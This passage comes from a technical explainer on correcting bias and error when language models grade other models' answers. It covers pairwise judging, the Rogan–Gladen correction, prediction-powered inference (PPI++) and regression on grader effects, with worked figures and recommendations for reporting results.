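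A model's name may not identify its version. Rao and Callison-Burch called most of their graders by undated names, and they warn that later requests under those names may return different verdicts. Verdicts can also change without an update. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on the same 82 items gave the same verdict on only 71. Before blaming a new version for a shift, one can regrade a sample of old answers to see how much of this variation to expect. Fixing the version prevents drift but doesn't remove any bias the version already had.

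### Asking which answer is better

Pairwise judging removes the effect of a grader's general tendency to give high marks, because the grader only picks the better answer.

Two graders can agree much more closely when they compare answers than when they score each answer on its own. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had two mid-sized open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, assess replies to people asking for personal advice. The graders judged how comforting or challenging each reply was, and how far it supported a realistic view of the situation and the person's own choice. They either scored each reply on its own or compared it with a human's reply to the same request.

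| Agreement between the two graders | Direct comparison | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of their preferences | .71 | .36 |
| Same direction on a pair of replies | 88% | 75% |

These figures cover 300 requests with six replies each. They measure agreement between two models rather than accuracy, and both models may favour the same kind of reply. The comparisons were also against a human reply, not between two policies.

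The advantage of comparisons seems to depend on what the graders assess. For the quality of the advice, separate scores worked about as well. When Kumar and colleagues picked training replies by comparing their quality, the trained model's truthfulness rose by 0.31 points on a 7-point scale as graded by Gemma and 0.24 as graded by Qwen. Picking replies by separate quality scores gave gains of 0.32 and 0.26. Each figure comes from a single training run.

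Pairwise judging shows which response is better but not by how much. Sood (2026) argues in *From Scores to Signs* that this loses little when the scores never measured the difference reliably. In the public data that Sood analysed, GPT-4.1-nano had scored 480 responses and given exactly 0.85 to 61 percent of them. Its scores correlated only weakly (r = 0.39) with those of the much stronger GPT-5, which served as the reference. Yet among pairs where neither model gave tied scores, the two models' scores ranked the responses in the same order 73.6 percent of the time.

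Sood's data also show how this approach fails when policies are close. In 49 comparisons between two policies' answers to the same prompt, GPT-4.1-nano gave equal scores 23 times and scored the better answer higher in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 came from comparisons with a policy that was unhelpful by design. On the two policies closer to the baseline, it was right in only 4 of 8 cases. These comparisons used separate scores, so they do not test whether seeing both answers together would help. Sood also cites research in which side-by-side judging amplified some biases.

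Reference labels can correct a win rate too. Sood proposes labelling a small share of the comparisons to estimate how often the preferred answer is really better, then averaging those probabilities over all the prompts. In the 480-response data, the first response in a pair was better 76.7 percent of the time when the grader scored it higher, 52.5 percent when the scores were equal and 29.4 percent when the grader scored it lower. Suppose a grader prefers policy B on 60 percent of prompts, rates the policies equal on 10 percent and prefers A on 30 percent. B's raw win rate is 65 percent if ties count as half, and the corrected rate is 60 percent with Sood's figures. The correction assumes that the probabilities in Sood's data also apply to these two policies.

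### Recovering true accuracy from s and f

For separate yes-or-no verdicts, the formula for measured accuracy can be turned around. Starting from p = f + Jθ, subtract f from both sides and divide by J:

θ = (p − f) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. The permissive grader in the running example has f = 0.30 and J = 0.68, and it scored policy A at 57.2 percent. The correction gives (0.572 − 0.30) / 0.68 = 0.40, which is A's true accuracy.

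In practice p, s and f are all estimates, and dividing by J magnifies their errors. If p is one point too high, the corrected accuracy is 1/J points too high, which is 1.5 points for the permissive grader and 4.8 for a grader with a J of 0.21. If f is one point too high, the corrected accuracy is too low by (1 − θ)/J points. If s is one point too high, it is too low by θ/J points. Variance depends on the squares of these errors, so J appears squared:

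variance of θ ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of graded answers without labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. Grading more answers reduces only the term with n, and shrinking the other two requires more labels.

The formula also shows which labels are most useful. For policy A under the permissive grader, f is much more uncertain than s and has more weight in the formula, so the best calibration set would have about five wrong answers for every right one. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a pilot set with about ten answers of each kind, estimating both error rates, and then choosing the split that gives the shortest interval. This works only if the researcher can influence how many right and wrong answers enter the set.

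### Adding the grader's scores to human labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from the labels instead of the grader's score. The version called PPI++ estimates true accuracy as

θ = (share right among labelled answers) + λ × (share accepted among unlabelled answers − share accepted among labelled answers)

The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose people label 200 of policy A's answers and find 37 percent right. The permissive grader accepts 55 percent of the same answers and 57.2 percent of 1,000 others. The labelled answers were apparently a little worse than average, so with λ = 0.56 the estimate rises 1.2 points to 38.2 percent.

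The researcher chooses λ to minimize the variance. λ is large when the grader's verdicts follow the labels closely, and it approaches zero as J approaches zero. A useless grader therefore leaves the human result almost unchanged, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, which is then close to zero.

The table shows the expected width of a 95 percent interval for policy A, whose true accuracy is 40 percent. It assumes 1,000 graded answers and another 200, drawn at random, that also have reference labels.

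| Grader | J | Labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.85 | ±6.8 points | ±5.5 | ±4.3 |
| Permissive | 0.68 | ±6.8 | ±8.7 | ±5.4 |
| s = 0.96, f = 0.75 | 0.21 | ±6.8 | ±26.0 | ±6.6 |

With the permissive grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the 200 labels alone. PPI++ is more precise than the labels alone in every row, but the improvement is negligible with the last grader.

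Chen, Lu and colleagues (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026) proved that this ordering holds generally. When samples are large and the labelled answers are drawn at random, even the original prediction-powered inference, which fixes λ at 1, has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can achieve. In their simulations with s = 0.6 and f = 0.4, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

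They also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. They used 10 percent of the votes as labels and repeated the analysis with 1,000 random splits. The 90 percent intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly uninformative. For some combinations of grader and models, the interval around the raw win rate never contained the true value.

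The advantage over labels alone was less clear. Each analysis had only 41 to 49 labels, and the usual formula for those labels gives intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points. The graders discriminated poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their grades could add little to the labels.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI++ when the labelled answers come from a different test. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased in large samples even if the calibration set has a different share of right answers, as long as s and f are the same in both sets. PPI++ assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored, and it can be biased if they are not.

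### One calibration set for two policies

To save labels, a researcher may want to estimate s and f on an old policy's answers and reuse them for a new one. With shared values, the corrected difference is

(pB − f)/J − (pA − f)/J = (pB − pA)/J

The false-accept rate cancels again, and the correction only divides the raw difference by J. This exactly reverses the shrinkage if the grader has the same error rates for both policies. If it does not, we can see what happens by dividing the earlier three-term formula by JA:

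corrected difference = (θB − θA) + [(1 − θB)(fB − fA) + θB(sB − sA)] / JA

The shared correction restores the true difference but also enlarges the error from unequal treatment. It can't fix a reversed ranking, because dividing the difference by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

PPI++ has the same problem. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ uses one policy's labels to score another, the estimate is unbiased only if λ equals 1/J, which makes the method identical to Rogan–Gladen. In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one policy and 0.6 for the other. The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals missed the true difference more often.

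### How the corrections did on Fiedler's questions

Fiedler applied these methods to the Gemma 3 and Qwen answers whose raw scores often gave the wrong order. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing policy and Gemma 3 a new one. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two policies. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each policy used twice as many labels. The table gives Gemma 3's lead in percentage points.

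| Subject and grader | True | Raw | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | Separate PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
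| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |

The shared correction moved the estimate further from the true value in all eight cases. In biology under Mistral Large, it divided a raw gap of −12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.38 to get −33.0, with a 95 percent interval from −49.3 to −19.4. It estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24.4 percent when the true figure was 76.6.

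Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the confident error in biology but left the comparison almost uninformative. With Mistral Large as the grader, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points because Gemma 3's J was only 0.09.

PPI++ was within about a point and a half of the truth in mathematics and law. In biology it ranked the right policy first but estimated its lead at about three times the true 4.8 points. The interval with Mistral Large, 5.9 to 23.7, just excluded the true lead, while the interval with Gemma 4, 4.2 to 22.4, just included it. Doubling the labels narrowed both intervals without changing the estimates much, so both then excluded the true lead.

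The overshoot probably came from the labelled questions. PPI++ relies mainly on the labels when J is low, and the overshoot was nearly the same with both graders. Gemma 3 may have done better relative to Qwen on the one-third of questions set aside for calibration than on the rest.

Fiedler concludes that PPI++ with labels for each policy was the most reliable of these methods, but that no method fully fixed the biology comparison. A shared set of labels can reduce labeling later, once a researcher has shown that a grader treats particular policies alike. Showing this requires labels for each policy, so a shared set doesn't reduce labeling for the first comparison.

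### Modelling the grader's effects

Regression offers another way to separate the grader's behaviour from the policy's, especially for marks on a scale. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, treat each mark as the result of an underlying score:

underlying score = overall average + grader effect + policy effect + effect of this grader on this policy

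The model also estimates the cut-off points that turn the underlying score into a mark from 1 to 10, so the step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

The grader effect captures a grader's general severity and cancels out when we compare two policies, but the last term, which captures favouritism, remains. A model without that term assumes that the grader shifts both policies' underlying scores equally, which is the assumption in dispute. The model also needs some human marks for its grader effects to measure departures from human judgment. Without them, it can only compare the model graders with one another.

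Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented example in which a researcher and two model graders mark answers from two policies. Each model grader belongs to the same family as one of the policies. In the regression results, one policy was better, both model graders were more severe than the researcher, and each seemed to favour its own family, though the evidence for favouritism was uncertain. Other versions of the regression add the length of the answer, the difficulty of each question, or a common average for all human graders. All the data were simulated, so the examples show how to separate these effects but not how large they are in real graders.

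The last term is easy to misread when verdicts are yes or no. Regressions on such data usually use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an answer passes. In the running example, policies A and B differ by 0.41 in log-odds by the reference labels but by 0.29 under the permissive grader, even though the grader has the same error rates for both. The regression would show an effect of this grader on these policies when the only cause is shrinkage. Comparing s and f directly avoids this mistake.

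### What shifting the scale repairs

The simplest way to correct marks on a scale is to add a constant. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and the three language models rated work lower on average than people did on six of their seven sets of ratings. On a set of essays by English learners, 36.3 percent of people's ratings were at levels 4 and 5, compared with at most 4.2 percent for any of these graders.

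Graders fell furthest short of human accuracy on the criteria they marked most severely. Rao and Callison-Burch then shifted each rating by the grader's average error on that criterion across all the other items. This removed the link between severity and inaccuracy. A constant shift can therefore correct the part of the error that comes from severity.

Correcting the score can't fix errors about particular pieces of work. On six of the seven sets, the language models repeated Jev's mistakes 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected after allowing for the severity they shared. On the essays, however, severity explained most of the repeated mistakes.

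The right shift can also depend on how researchers prepare the labels. Nearly half of the essay labels came from human averages that fell exactly halfway between two levels. Perplexity's Decider, another classifier in the study, was 0.46 levels too severe when Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these averages up, and almost exactly right when they rounded them down.

Correcting the difference between two policies' scores requires a separate constant for each policy, and estimating these constants requires labels for both. Subtracting each policy's average error from its score is the original form of prediction-powered inference, with λ set to 1.

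### Reporting one comparison

Suppose a grader accepts 57.4 percent of the answers a baseline policy, A, gives to 1,000 questions and 69.4 percent of those a newly trained policy, B, gives. A researcher draws 300 of the questions at random and has experts label both policies' answers to each, which takes 600 labels. By these labels, A is right on 120 questions and B on 144. Both are right on 102, B alone on 42 and A alone on 18.

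The labels give the grader's error rates for each policy:

| | Policy A | Policy B | B minus A, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-accept rate, s | 117 of 120 (97.5%) | 141 of 144 (97.9%) | +0.4 points (−3.2 to 4.1) |
| False-accept rate, f | 54 of 180 (30.0%) | 70 of 156 (44.9%) | +14.9 points (4.6 to 25.2) |
| Discrimination, J | 0.675 | 0.530 | −0.145 (−0.254 to −0.035) |

The grader accepts B's wrong answers more often than A's, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. Part of B's lead therefore comes from the grader's errors, and the researcher should not use one policy's error rates to correct the other's score.

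To apply PPI++ to the comparison, the researcher subtracts A's result from B's on each question, which keeps the pairing. B leads by 8.0 points according to the labels. Under the grader, B's lead is 13.3 points on the labelled questions and 11.4 on the other 700, so the labelled questions seem to favour B slightly. PPI++ with λ = 0.23 therefore lowers the estimate by 0.4 points to 7.6. The intervals below assume that the grader's mistakes on the two answers to a question are independent. With real data, the researcher would resample whole questions instead.

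| Method | B's lead in points | 95% interval | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 12.0 | 8.3 to 15.7 | This grader accepts more of B's answers |
| Shared correction, using A's s and f | 17.8 | 12.0 to 23.5 | None about accuracy, because f differs |
| Labels alone | 8.0 | 3.0 to 13.0 | B is more accurate |
| Labels and grader, PPI++ | 7.6 | 2.9 to 12.2 | B is more accurate, probably by 3 to 12 points |

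The raw interval is the narrowest, but it describes the grader's verdicts rather than the policies' accuracy. PPI++ is only slightly more precise than the labels alone, because comparing the policies on the same questions has already removed much of the variation.

A report of this result should give the grader's exact version and instructions, the number of labels for each policy, and how the researcher chose the questions. Fiedler also recommends naming the correction and stating which sources of random variation the intervals cover, such as the choice of questions, the calibration set or repeated grading. If these checks reveal a problem, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable estimate. With 100 labelled questions instead of 300, the PPI++ interval would extend about 8 points on either side of the estimate. A lead of 7.6 points would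 then be compatible with no difference, and the researcher could report only that the grader accepted more of B's answers.
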